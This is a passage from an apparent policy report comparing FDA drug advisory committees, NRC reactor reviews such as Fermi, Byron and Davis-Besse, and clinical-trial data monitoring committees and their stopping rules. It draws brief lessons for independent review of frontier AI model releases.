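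Kelsey's method worked only because she met every deadline. In October 1962 Congress ended the automatic approval of drugs when a review deadline passed, and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. A drug is no longer approved by default when an FDA reviewer needs more time or falls ill.

### The cost of delaying useful drugs

Kelsey's delay of thalidomide is famous because she turned out to be right. If another reviewer used the same method to delay a drug that would have saved thousands of people, hardly anyone would know. Critics of the FDA argue that this makes regulators too cautious. When an approved drug hurts people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but people who die waiting for a drug usually never learn that it could have helped them. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained in 1974 that he could not find any case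 of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half, without making the remaining drugs noticeably better. His critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries, so the law could not explain the whole decline.

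Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that made companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years had been lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. If these figures are even roughly right, slow reviews had been causing the loss of far more years of life than they saved.

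Reviews can also be too fast. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. Hurried reviewers probably missed things or dropped doubts they could not resolve in time.

The evidence on delay is strong, but it supports hiring more reviewers more than it supports removing the FDA's power to refuse approval. The FDA kept that power throughout the 1990s and became much faster. By the 2000s, it completed its first review of a new drug sooner, on average, than its European and Canadian counterparts.

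How cautious a regulator should be also depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the usual statistical standard for trials is too strict for deadly illnesses with few treatments, such as pancreatic cancer, and can be too lenient for milder ones. Woodcock made a similar argument about Duchenne.

The claim about blame is less convincing than it was in 1974. Patients with serious diseases have since organised, and officials hear from them directly. The eteplirsen committee faced a room full of families, and Woodcock had met their representatives many times. With both eteplirsen and aducanumab, most of the pressure on the FDA came from people who wanted the drug approved. Officials may still be too cautious about conditions whose patients have not organised.

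### The decline and return of the committees in 2025 and 2026

Marty Makary defended the committees before he became commissioner in 2025. In 2022 he called it a "slap in the face to science" when the FDA approved Covid boosters for teenagers without consulting one. As commissioner, he restricted drug company employees from serving on the committees and convened panels of his own. The watchdog Diana Zuckerman said his panel on hormone therapy was packed with people who agreed with him.

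In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away from" committee votes on individual drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, he thought that the meetings took a great deal of work and that the refusal letters the FDA had begun to publish gave the public much the same information. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that meetings let outsiders comment before the agency decides, whereas letters explain the decision afterwards. Publishing refusal letters also does not reveal doubts about drugs that the agency approves, and the problem with aducanumab was its approval.

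The bank Jefferies counted seven committee meetings on drugs in 2025, and the FDA went against three of the votes. It approved two drugs that committees had opposed and rejected one that a committee had supported. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* compares this 43% rate with 16% for 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to prove that the agency's attitude had changed, because three or more departures would happen by chance about 9% of the time at the old rate. The fall in the number of meetings is much clearer evidence of a change in attitude.

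No committee met between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. Makary then left, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, restored the routine use of committees. He also asked them about disputed decisions made under Makary, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026).

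At several of these meetings, committees favoured products that the FDA had turned away. In June a committee unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had declined to review earlier in the year, as Alvarado (2026) reported in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*. In July another committee considered RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, which the FDA had rejected twice. Members voted 10–3 that the trial results were clinically meaningful, as Carey reported in *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*. The agency approved the drug a week later.

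The melanoma drug RP1 is the clearest case here of a committee changing the agency's mind. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, writes that the members disputed FDA scientists' arguments, and that advisers, doctors and patients together persuaded the agency to reconsider. The committee corrected what it saw as excessive caution by the agency, rather than a failure to heed a warning. It is still uncertain whether the committee was right. About a quarter of patients responded in a trial with no comparison group, and a larger trial will report in late 2027.

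The day before the RP1 vote, the same committee opposed deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2025, the FDA had cancelled a committee meeting on the therapy and rejected it. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency rejected the therapy again in November 2026 and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including changing its statistical plan after the fact. The decision matched the committee's vote, but the FDA already had doubts, so the vote may not have affected the decision.

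A July meeting on peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics sell as health treatments, shows how much a committee's advice depends on its members. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favoured wider access to peptides. BioCentury reported that seven panel members had ties to peptide businesses, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. The outside advisers were less cautious than the agency's staff and narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantial evidence that the peptides are safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

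Within about 18 months, the FDA's leaders nearly stopped using the committees and then brought them back, with no change in the law. The next leader could reverse course again. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the agency had another temporary head and that some analysts did not expect a permanent one before the end of Trump's term.

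## Safety committees and licensing boards for US nuclear reactors

American nuclear regulators have an advisory committee much like the FDA's, but they also use panels that hold something like a trial over a disputed licence and can refuse it. A reactor's owner, like the developer of a frontier model, spends most of the money before anyone finally decides whether the reactor can run. The nuclear cases therefore show how well a reviewer's power holds up when a refusal would waste a large investment.

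### Who can stop a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed them, but it also promoted nuclear power and so had a stake in the projects it judged. The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it.

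| Body | Members | Power | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Up to 15 outside experts, appointed by the Commission | Advisory | The Commission |
| Atomic Safety and Licensing Board | Usually a lawyer and two technical experts, chosen from a standing panel | Can approve or refuse a contested licence, or attach conditions | The Commission; until 1991 an Appeal Board heard appeals first |
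| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Five commissioners, with a large technical staff | Can refuse a licence or order a running reactor to shut down | The courts, or Congress through a new law |

The advisory committee dates from 1953. *NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* quotes the committee's legal duty to advise on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on proposed safety standards. The law requires the committee to review every application to build or operate a power reactor, so the NRC cannot avoid the committee's advice on a new reactor by not calling a meeting, as the FDA can with its advisers on a new drug.

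A licensing board depends on outsiders to bring it disputes. Residents, a state or a campaign group must object to an application and show that they have a specific, arguable complaint, called a contention. The board then hears witnesses under oath, and the objectors can question the company's engineers and the NRC's staff. The staff, rather than the board, usually handle any weakness that no objector raises.

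### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie. The site was about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 miles from Toledo, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The reactor was to be a fast breeder, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, with liquid sodium as the coolant. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months earlier, and engineers did not yet fully understand why it had been unstable.

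The advisory committee wrote to the AEC in June that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public, though it had no facts that clearly showed the reactor to be unsafe at that site. Members wanted to know whether the reactor might share the Idaho reactor's instability, and whether melted fuel could collect into a mass that would restart the nuclear reaction with enough force to break open the containment building. They recommended a larger programme of experiments.

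The AEC did not publish the letter. Thomas Murray, a commissioner who opposed the project, told Congress about it. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, believed that the company could prove the reactor safe before it ran. On 4 August the AEC issued a conditional construction permit, despite a committee report that the Supreme Court later called "at best noncommittal" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw).

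The AEC had overridden its advisers, but it had mostly postponed their question rather than rejected it. The company could build the reactor at its own financial risk but could not operate it until the company had resolved the doubts about its safety.

Congress objected to the secrecy as much as to the permit. In 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which mainly concerned insurance against nuclear accidents. The law also gave the committee a permanent legal basis, made its review of power reactors compulsory and required its reports to be public. The committee had failed to change the AEC's decision about Fermi, but because of the dispute, the AEC could no longer set aside the committee's reports in secret. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trust have no comparable duty to publish.

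Several trade unions, led by the car workers, challenged the permit in court, arguing that the AEC had to be satisfied about safety before construction began. An appeals court agreed in 1960, but in June 1961 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for the AEC. The majority held that the AEC could wait to make its definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. It would not assume that the money already spent would lead officials to neglect their duty at that point.

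Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. He wrote that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency would want responsibility for a useless plant. This is a serious problem for any body that reviews a finished product, including an AI model after months of expensive training. Reviewing earlier avoids the problem but gives reviewers less evidence.

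The later review of Fermi was fairly careful. By 1962, experiments had traced the Idaho reactor's instability to fuel rods that bent as they heated up, a fault designers could prevent. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted operation at up to 1 megawatt of heat, one two-hundredth of the planned full power. The company would use the results to prepare for higher power. Strauss had been right that research could settle the main doubt during construction. However, Fermi does not refute Douglas, because the research turned out well and nobody had to tell the company to abandon a completed reactor.

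On 5 October 1966, part of the fuel in the Enrico Fermi 1 reactor melted as operators were raising the power. A piece of zirconium had come loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. The operators shut the reactor down, the melted fuel did not restart a nuclear reaction, and the public was not exposed to dangerous radiation. The company took more than a year to identify the loose metal. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) shows that the committee was still reviewing preparations for a restart in December 1969. The reactor did not run again until 1970, and it stopped in 1972.

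The melting at Fermi came from a blocked channel, whereas the committee had worried in 1956 about an unstable reactor and what melted fuel might do. The zirconium was part of a safety feature meant to spread melted fuel so that it could not gather in one place. The accident is good evidence for the committee's more modest point that the builders did not yet know enough about how such a reactor could fail. It is weaker evidence for the claim, often made by critics of nuclear power, that experts had predicted the disaster.

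### The refusal of a licence at Byron

On 13 January 1984, a licensing board refused an operating licence to Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility that had nearly finished the first of two reactors near Byron, Illinois. No board had previously refused an operating licence outright. The reactors had cost billions of dollars, so the board faced the pressure Douglas had described, but it resisted.

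The dispute concerned quality assurance, the checks meant to show that a plant has been built according to its design. Contractors employed inspectors to examine welds, cables and other work. In 1982 NRC staff found that contractors had used defective procedures to certify some inspectors, so signed inspection records were weaker proof that the work was sound. According to proposed findings in the NRC's case file, this open question kept the board from making the findings needed for a licence.

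Commonwealth Edison had already started to address the problem by having qualified inspectors recheck samples of the work done by inspectors whose qualifications were in doubt. If the samples were good, the rest of the work probably was too. But the board had closed its hearings without fully examining this programme, and it refused the licence rather than approve the plant based on results that had not been tested before it.

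The company appealed. In May an Appeal Board agreed that the evidence did not support a licence, but it sent the case back for another hearing on the rechecked work. According to a later NRC appeal decision, the Appeal Board kept control of the company's appeal in the meantime. The five commissioners could have intervened, but they voted unanimously not to review the Appeal Board's decision (Chilk, 1984, *ALAB-770*). In October, after hearing the new evidence, the licensing board lifted its order and authorised a licence. The NRC issued the full-power licence in February 1985.

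The Appeal Board had therefore turned a refusal into a delay. This partial override was reasonable because it left the burden of proof on the company and gave it a chance to meet it. The FDA does much the same when it declines to approve a drug and lists the missing evidence.

The refusal's effect on safety is harder to identify. The second hearing did not reveal that Byron was dangerous, and the company had begun its rechecking before the board ruled. NRC staff would probably have reviewed the results anyway. But the board made the company defend its method and results under questioning before the plant ran. This made the eventual approval more trustworthy, though it left the company facing nine months of uncertainty.

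Byron only partly fits the definition of a corrected warning, because NRC staff had reported the inspectors' poor certification themselves rather than ignoring it. The board disagreed with the staff about how much proof the company had to provide before it could get a licence.

The case also depended heavily on objectors. The League of Women Voters of Rockford hired a lawyer, Jane Whicher, for the 1983 hearings. In a statement in the NRC's records, the League said she had exposed serious deficiencies that "would not have been litigated otherwise", although the objectors had little money. The League was praising its own side, but a board could rule only on disputes that somebody brought. An AI review panel that worked this way would need people outside the developer who could see enough evidence to object and could afford to do so.

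### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In February 2001, engineers found dangerous cracks in the nozzles of a reactor similar to Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor that had been running since the 1970s. Nozzles are metal tubes that pass through the reactor's steel lid so that control rods can move in and out. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor could blow the nozzle out and let cooling water escape.

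In August the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown, at the end of March 2002. A senior NRC official wrote in an internal memo that the company "has not provided sufficient information to justify deferral". The official also announced an order that would close the reactor by the end of the year unless FirstEnergy could show reasonable assurance of safety. Staff drafted the order, which survives as the NRC's *Order Modifying License*, but the agency never issued it.

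After further meetings in November, NRC managers accepted a compromise that let the reactor run until 16 February 2002, with precautions such as a lower operating temperature. That date was almost exactly halfway between the two sides' deadlines, so it looks more like the result of bargaining than of a calculation about cracks.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on the agreed day. In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

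The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported on the decision in December 2002. He concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. He also thought the NRC had come to expect near-absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when it should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance of safety.

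The NRC rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), Chairman Meserve replied that the commissioners all considered one of the five findings partly correct and the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He described the extension as "a slight delay". Brian Sheron, an NRC official, had already argued in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that the December date was a request, not a legal requirement. He also denied an allegation by David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, that managers had overridden their staff.

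The NRC had some good arguments. Its staff were weighing the risk of cracked nozzles, and nobody at the agency knew about the cavity. A regulator may also consider cost when two dates are about equally safe. FirstEnergy employees had also knowingly given the NRC false information in 2001 to keep the reactor running, as the company admitted in 2006, when it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

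But the inspector general was right about the burden of proof. In its own memo, the NRC had found the company's evidence insufficient. According to a critic's letter published by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, staff had judged four of five safety principles unmet. The best response to weak evidence was to shut down the reactor and inspect it, which would have settled the matter within weeks. As with thalidomide, doubts about one danger would have justified a precaution that also protected against a greater danger nobody had yet found. The NRC instead let the reactor run for another 47 days, partly on the word of a company whose earlier answers had not satisfied it. The congressional auditors also found that the NRC had no specific guidance for such decisions and had used a flawed estimate that understated the risk.

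At Davis-Besse, the third step of the four-step model failed even though the NRC had full legal power to act. Staff took a warning seriously enough to draft an order, but their managers did not use it. Neither the advisory committee nor a licensing board decided the matter, so no independent reviewer could insist on the earlier date. Once the cavity was visible, the NRC readily placed the plant under special supervision, and Davis-Besse did not restart until March 2004.

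### Executive Order 14300 and the advisory committee

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, directing the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months to speed up reactor licensing. The order also called for cutting the advisory committee's staff and functions to "the minimum necessary" under the law and limiting its licensing reviews to "truly novel" or noteworthy issues (Federal Register, 2025).

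The NRC planned a rule called "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions" for June 2026, according to *NRC's Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. It published the rule on 17 November, six days before the president's deadline, and dropped "Rescission" from the title. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors that welcomes the change, describes the rule's main effects.

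| Committee's work | Earlier rules | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| New reactors | Broad review of safety | Review of novel or noteworthy issues in equipment important to safety |
| Licence renewals | Automatic review | Review only if the Commission asks |
| General safety studies | The committee could start its own, and the NRC had 90 days to respond to proposals for new rules | The committee needs the Commission's approval to start one |
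| NRC safety research | Broad review every three years | Large cut in this work |

The committee already seems to work in the narrower way. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) for Long Mott, a planned group of four gas-cooled reactors in Texas, says that the committee reviewed only "the unique, novel, and noteworthy topics". The committee reported in October, a month before the rule came out.

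Supporters of the rule think the committee had become a second regulator. Gayed objects that it rechecked work the NRC's technical staff had already finished, including renewals for plants with decades of safe operation. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the committee's members should focus on unfamiliar designs. Greg Halnon, who chairs the committee, endorsed the rule in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). His support deserves some weight, although the Commission appoints the committee's members.

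The expected savings from renewals are less impressive than supporters suggest. Gayed cites an NRC estimate that each of 85 renewals would save 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel. That comes to about 7,400 hours and $2 million, a tiny sum beside the revenue from running 85 reactors for another 20 years. Reducing the research reviews would save another 73,100 hours, about nine-tenths of the total time saved. Removing the committee could still shorten a renewal by weeks or months, which these figures do not measure.

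Critics have good reason to worry about the focus on novelty. Both accidents described above began with ordinary faults: a loose piece of metal at Fermi and leaking boric acid at Davis-Besse. Engineers had known for years that the acid corrodes steel, and the plant had no unusual technology. A committee confined to novel issues would have little reason to look at an old plant of a familiar type. But the committee had its broader role in 2001 and did not find the cavity, so a wider remit does not guarantee that it will catch such problems.

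The committee's loss of the right to start its own studies may matter more, because a review body that chooses its own subjects can pursue a warning that managers would prefer to leave alone. Under the new rule, the committee must first ask the Commission for permission, even though it may want to question the Commission's own judgement.

The NRC also limited debate by making the change through a direct final rule, which takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives "significant adverse comments" by 17 December. If it does, it must instead proceed with an ordinary proposed rule, which it published the same day as the direct final rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) criticises the procedure as a way to make the change with less scrutiny than usual.

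The rule cannot remove the committee's review of new reactors, because Congress required that review by law. Congress could remove it by passing a new law, and in July House Democrats warned about a bill that would limit these independent reviews (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). Even so, the committee's legal basis has given it more protection than the FDA's committees have.

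### Faster hearings and fixed deadlines

The president's order, Executive Order 14300, also requires the NRC to decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running, according to a summary by the state of Oklahoma. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can charge the applicant. An application is not automatically approved if the NRC misses its deadline.

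To meet these limits, the NRC has changed its hearings. In April 2026, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the requirements for hearings that must take place even when nobody objects. In October, the agency finished a rule for contested cases, which licensing boards hear. According to the agency's explanation in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most of these hearings should take about a year and the simplest about six months, whereas earlier ones often took several years. Hearings will also start as soon as a board admits a contention, instead of after NRC staff complete their technical review.

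Starting early could make a board more useful, because a company can fix a fault more cheaply while the design is still on paper, and the board will feel less of the pressure Douglas described. The rule leaves the safety standards for a licence unchanged, and Nieh says it preserves public participation.

The disadvantage is that objectors may have to argue before the best evidence exists. At Byron, their case relied on a fault that NRC staff had found during an inspection. If the review runs alongside the hearing and staff find such a fault late, objectors will have to ask the board to admit a new complaint, and they will have less time to find experts and read the documents. This schedule will be easier for a company with a permanent legal team than for a local group like the League of Women Voters.

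Supporters of the order reply that delay also does harm. A reactor that opens two years late leaves its customers relying on other power, often from coal or gas, and the additional interest can ruin a project. Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports that experts convened by the American Nuclear Society, a professional association, predicted soon after the signing that Trump's nuclear orders would benefit the industry. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) described the restructured agency as "built for speed without sacrificing safety" and credited the order with a series of licensing firsts.

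A count of licences can support the first half of that description but not the second, because a mistake in a reactor review may not show for years. As at the FDA in the 1990s, much will depend on whether the NRC has enough reviewers to meet its deadlines. Trump's order shortens those deadlines and requires the NRC to cut staff, though it allows the teams that license new reactors to grow. If those teams grow enough, the NRC may work faster without missing more problems. Otherwise its reviewers will have to drop some questions to finish on time, and the advisory committee will have less freedom to pursue them.

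## Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

A data monitoring committee is a small group of outside experts who review a clinical trial's data while doctors are still giving patients the experimental treatment. Drug advisers and reactor licensing boards, by contrast, usually judge a finished application. The committee can see how each group of patients is faring, which the company and the doctors running the trial cannot see. After each review, it recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. It has only advisory power, but its advice has ended some very expensive projects within days.

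### How a committee works

In most large drug trials, a computer assigns patients at random to the new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. This keeps people's hopes from influencing the results, but it also hides some dangers. If a 70-year-old has a heart attack, the doctor cannot tell whether the drug caused it, because people of that age have heart attacks anyway. Somebody has to compare the two groups before the trial ends to see whether heart attacks are more common among patients taking the drug.

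Advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed formal data monitoring committees in 1967. They thought people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about early results and should not see them, according to the FDA's draft industry guide, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Drug companies began to use the committees more widely in the 1990s. American rules require one only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness. *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 40% of registered trials in children reported having a committee.

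The sponsor, the company or other organisation behind a trial, usually helps choose the committee's members and pays them. Most are doctors who know the disease, and at least one should be a statistician. The FDA advises against choosing anyone who has other financial ties to the sponsor or its competitors, or who already holds strong views about the treatment. A written charter sets out when the committee will meet, what data it will see and what it may recommend. The sponsor can attend an open session about matters such as recruitment, then leaves while the members discuss how the results compare between treatment groups.

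Managers often learn only the recommendation from the closed session. In one trial of stopping antibiotics, the steering committee hears only whether to continue the trial, according to the protocol, *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*. This prevents managers from explaining away an awkward result before the reviewers consider it.

Most data monitoring committee recommendations are to continue the trial. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* examined 586 trial reports that mentioned an analysis before the planned end. About 22% of the trials had stopped early: 53 because the treatment was clearly working, 28 because it was unlikely to show a benefit, 22 because of harm and 26 for other reasons. Some of these trials may have had no committee, so the figures measure how often trials end because of early results, not how often committees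 end them.

### Why sponsors follow the advice

The sponsor makes the final decision and can legally reject the committee's recommendation to stop a trial. There seems to be no published count of how often sponsors do this. Sponsors complied in the well-known cases, including those below, but those cases are well known because the trials stopped. If a sponsor rejected its committee's advice, the public might never have learned of it.

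Still, a sponsor has strong reasons to comply. An ethics committee must approve a trial in advance and can withdraw its approval. Some trials also require their leaders to report any disagreement with the monitors. In a bowel cancer trial described in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the steering committee makes the final decision but must tell the ethics committee if it does not follow the monitors' advice.

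Regulators can also learn of a committee's concerns. An American sponsor must investigate a safety concern the committee raises and report it to the FDA if the drug may well be responsible. The FDA can suspend a trial, and it may ask for the committee's records after the trial ends. If a patient dies after the sponsor rejected a recommendation to stop, the family's lawyers will have a dated document showing that it was warned.

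Besides taking a legal risk, a sponsor that refused to follow the committee's recommendation could ruin the trial's scientific value. To argue with the committee, a manager would need to see the comparison between groups. Regulators and journal editors could then suspect that this knowledge had influenced how the sponsor ran the rest of the trial, and they might not believe the result.

An AI company that rejects its safety committee's advice faces few of these consequences. It doesn't need an ethics board's approval to release a model, and customers can use the model even if no one trusts the safety report.

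### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A committee that looks at the data several times is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Statisticians compare two groups with a test statistic, *z*, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, the amount by which such a difference typically varies by chance. With a single look at the end of a trial, they usually call a result significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A treatment with no effect passes this test 5% of the time. If researchers apply the same test at every look and stop as soon as a result passes, false positives become more common. In simulations, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found a false positive rate above 8% with two looks and about 11% with four.

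The O'Brien-Fleming boundary limits the risk of a false alarm from repeated looks at the data by requiring very strong evidence at first and less as the data accumulate. With *K* equally spaced looks, the z-score needed at look *k* is *C*√(*K*/*k*), where statisticians choose *C* to keep the total risk at 5%. For five looks, *C* is about 2.04.

| Look | Share of the data collected | *z* needed to stop | How often chance alone gives a gap this large at that look |
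|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | About 1 in 195,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | About 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | About 1 in 117 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | About 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | About 1 in 24 |

When the groups are equal in size and deaths are fairly rare, *z* is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of the total number of deaths. Suppose 30 patients have died on one treatment and 15 on the other. The difference is 15 and the square root of 45 is about 6.7, so *z* is about 2.24. At any of the first four looks, the committee would let the trial continue, but at the fifth it would count the difference as real.

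The Pocock boundary, which *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* lists among the best known, spreads the risk differently. It uses the same critical value at every look, about 2.41 with five looks, which makes it easier to stop a trial early but harder to show success at the end.

Fixing the boundary before anyone has seen results matters as much as its exact shape. Once the data are in, a sponsor who wants to continue and a worried doctor who wants to stop can each find respectable statistical reasons for calling the gap too small or large enough. If they agreed on a boundary of 3.23 a year earlier, they only have to calculate *z* and compare it with that number. Members can still weigh other evidence, but anyone who wants to depart from the rule has to explain why.

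Committees usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, the plan for a trial of a ventilation technique, set the threshold for harm at higher mortality with a *p*-value below 0.01, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred times. That corresponds to a *z* of about 2.58 at either interim analysis, well below the early O'Brien-Fleming values. The lower threshold increases the risk of abandoning a good treatment because of bad luck.

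### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors gave such patients encainide or flecainide, which suppress the extra beats. The FDA had approved both drugs for other rhythm problems. The US government sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

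The trial's safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989 and found that 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died over an average of 10 months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). By the rough formula, *z* is about 3.8, which is high enough to stop the trial at any look in the table except the first. The government institute behind the trial announced the findings within about two weeks and recommended halting both drugs. A later count found 63 deaths among 755 treated patients and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

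The makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the drugs at the time. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, writes that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known potential to cause dangerous rhythms. Most doctors, though, had trusted the plausible theory that suppressing extra heartbeats would help patients live longer. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but nobody had checked whether they prolonged patients' lives.

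The announcement angered doctors, who learned of it from newspapers at the same time as their frightened patients. Maloney reports the government's argument that informing doctors first would have taken months and might have led to more deaths. The board was in an unusually strong position because it was independent of both the investigators and the manufacturers, and the sponsor was a public institute with no sales to lose.

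### Torcetrapib

In 2006, Pfizer was counting on torcetrapib, a drug that raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, to revive its sales. The main trial compared torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, with atorvastatin alone in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. In the last week of November, a Pfizer executive told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval, Patient Care Online reported.

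On 2 December, the monitoring board told Pfizer that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer had not seen the comparison before, and a month earlier the board had reported no reason to stop the trial, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). The company ended all its torcetrapib trials and the drug's development the same day, Agovino reported in *Pfizer ends cholesterol drug trials*.

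The difference in deaths in the torcetrapib trial gives a *z* of about 2.7. Patients had been in the trial for a median of 550 days, about a third of the planned four and a half years, according to NEJM Journal Watch. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have required a *z* above 3.2 at that stage, but the difference would have crossed the looser mortality boundary used in the ventilation trial. A committee may therefore want a separate rule for harm, because waiting to meet the stricter standard could have meant many more deaths.

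Torcetrapib does not count as a corrected warning, because Pfizer's managers were blinded to the comparison of deaths and so could not have discounted it before an outside body made its recommendation. If they had followed the death counts month by month while preparing an approval application, they might have stopped just as quickly, or they might have waited for a few more deaths to be sure.

### VIGOR and the heart risks of Vioxx

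Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. VIGOR, a trial that began in January 1999, tested this in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took rofecoxib, at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and half took the older painkiller naproxen.

Rofecoxib did protect the stomach. Patients taking it had 56 confirmed ulcers, bleeds or perforations, compared with 121 on naproxen, according to the FDA statistician Li in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen (*z* was about 3.3 by the end of the trial). Twenty-two patients died in the rofecoxib group and 15 in the naproxen group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*z* was about 1.2).

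The committee saw the heart problems accumulate, but at its last meeting, in December 1999, it decided that they were not serious enough to stop the trial and asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Members later explained to the broadcaster NPR that they could not tell whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them by making blood less likely to clot. Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a blog post on NPR's investigation, quotes this explanation.

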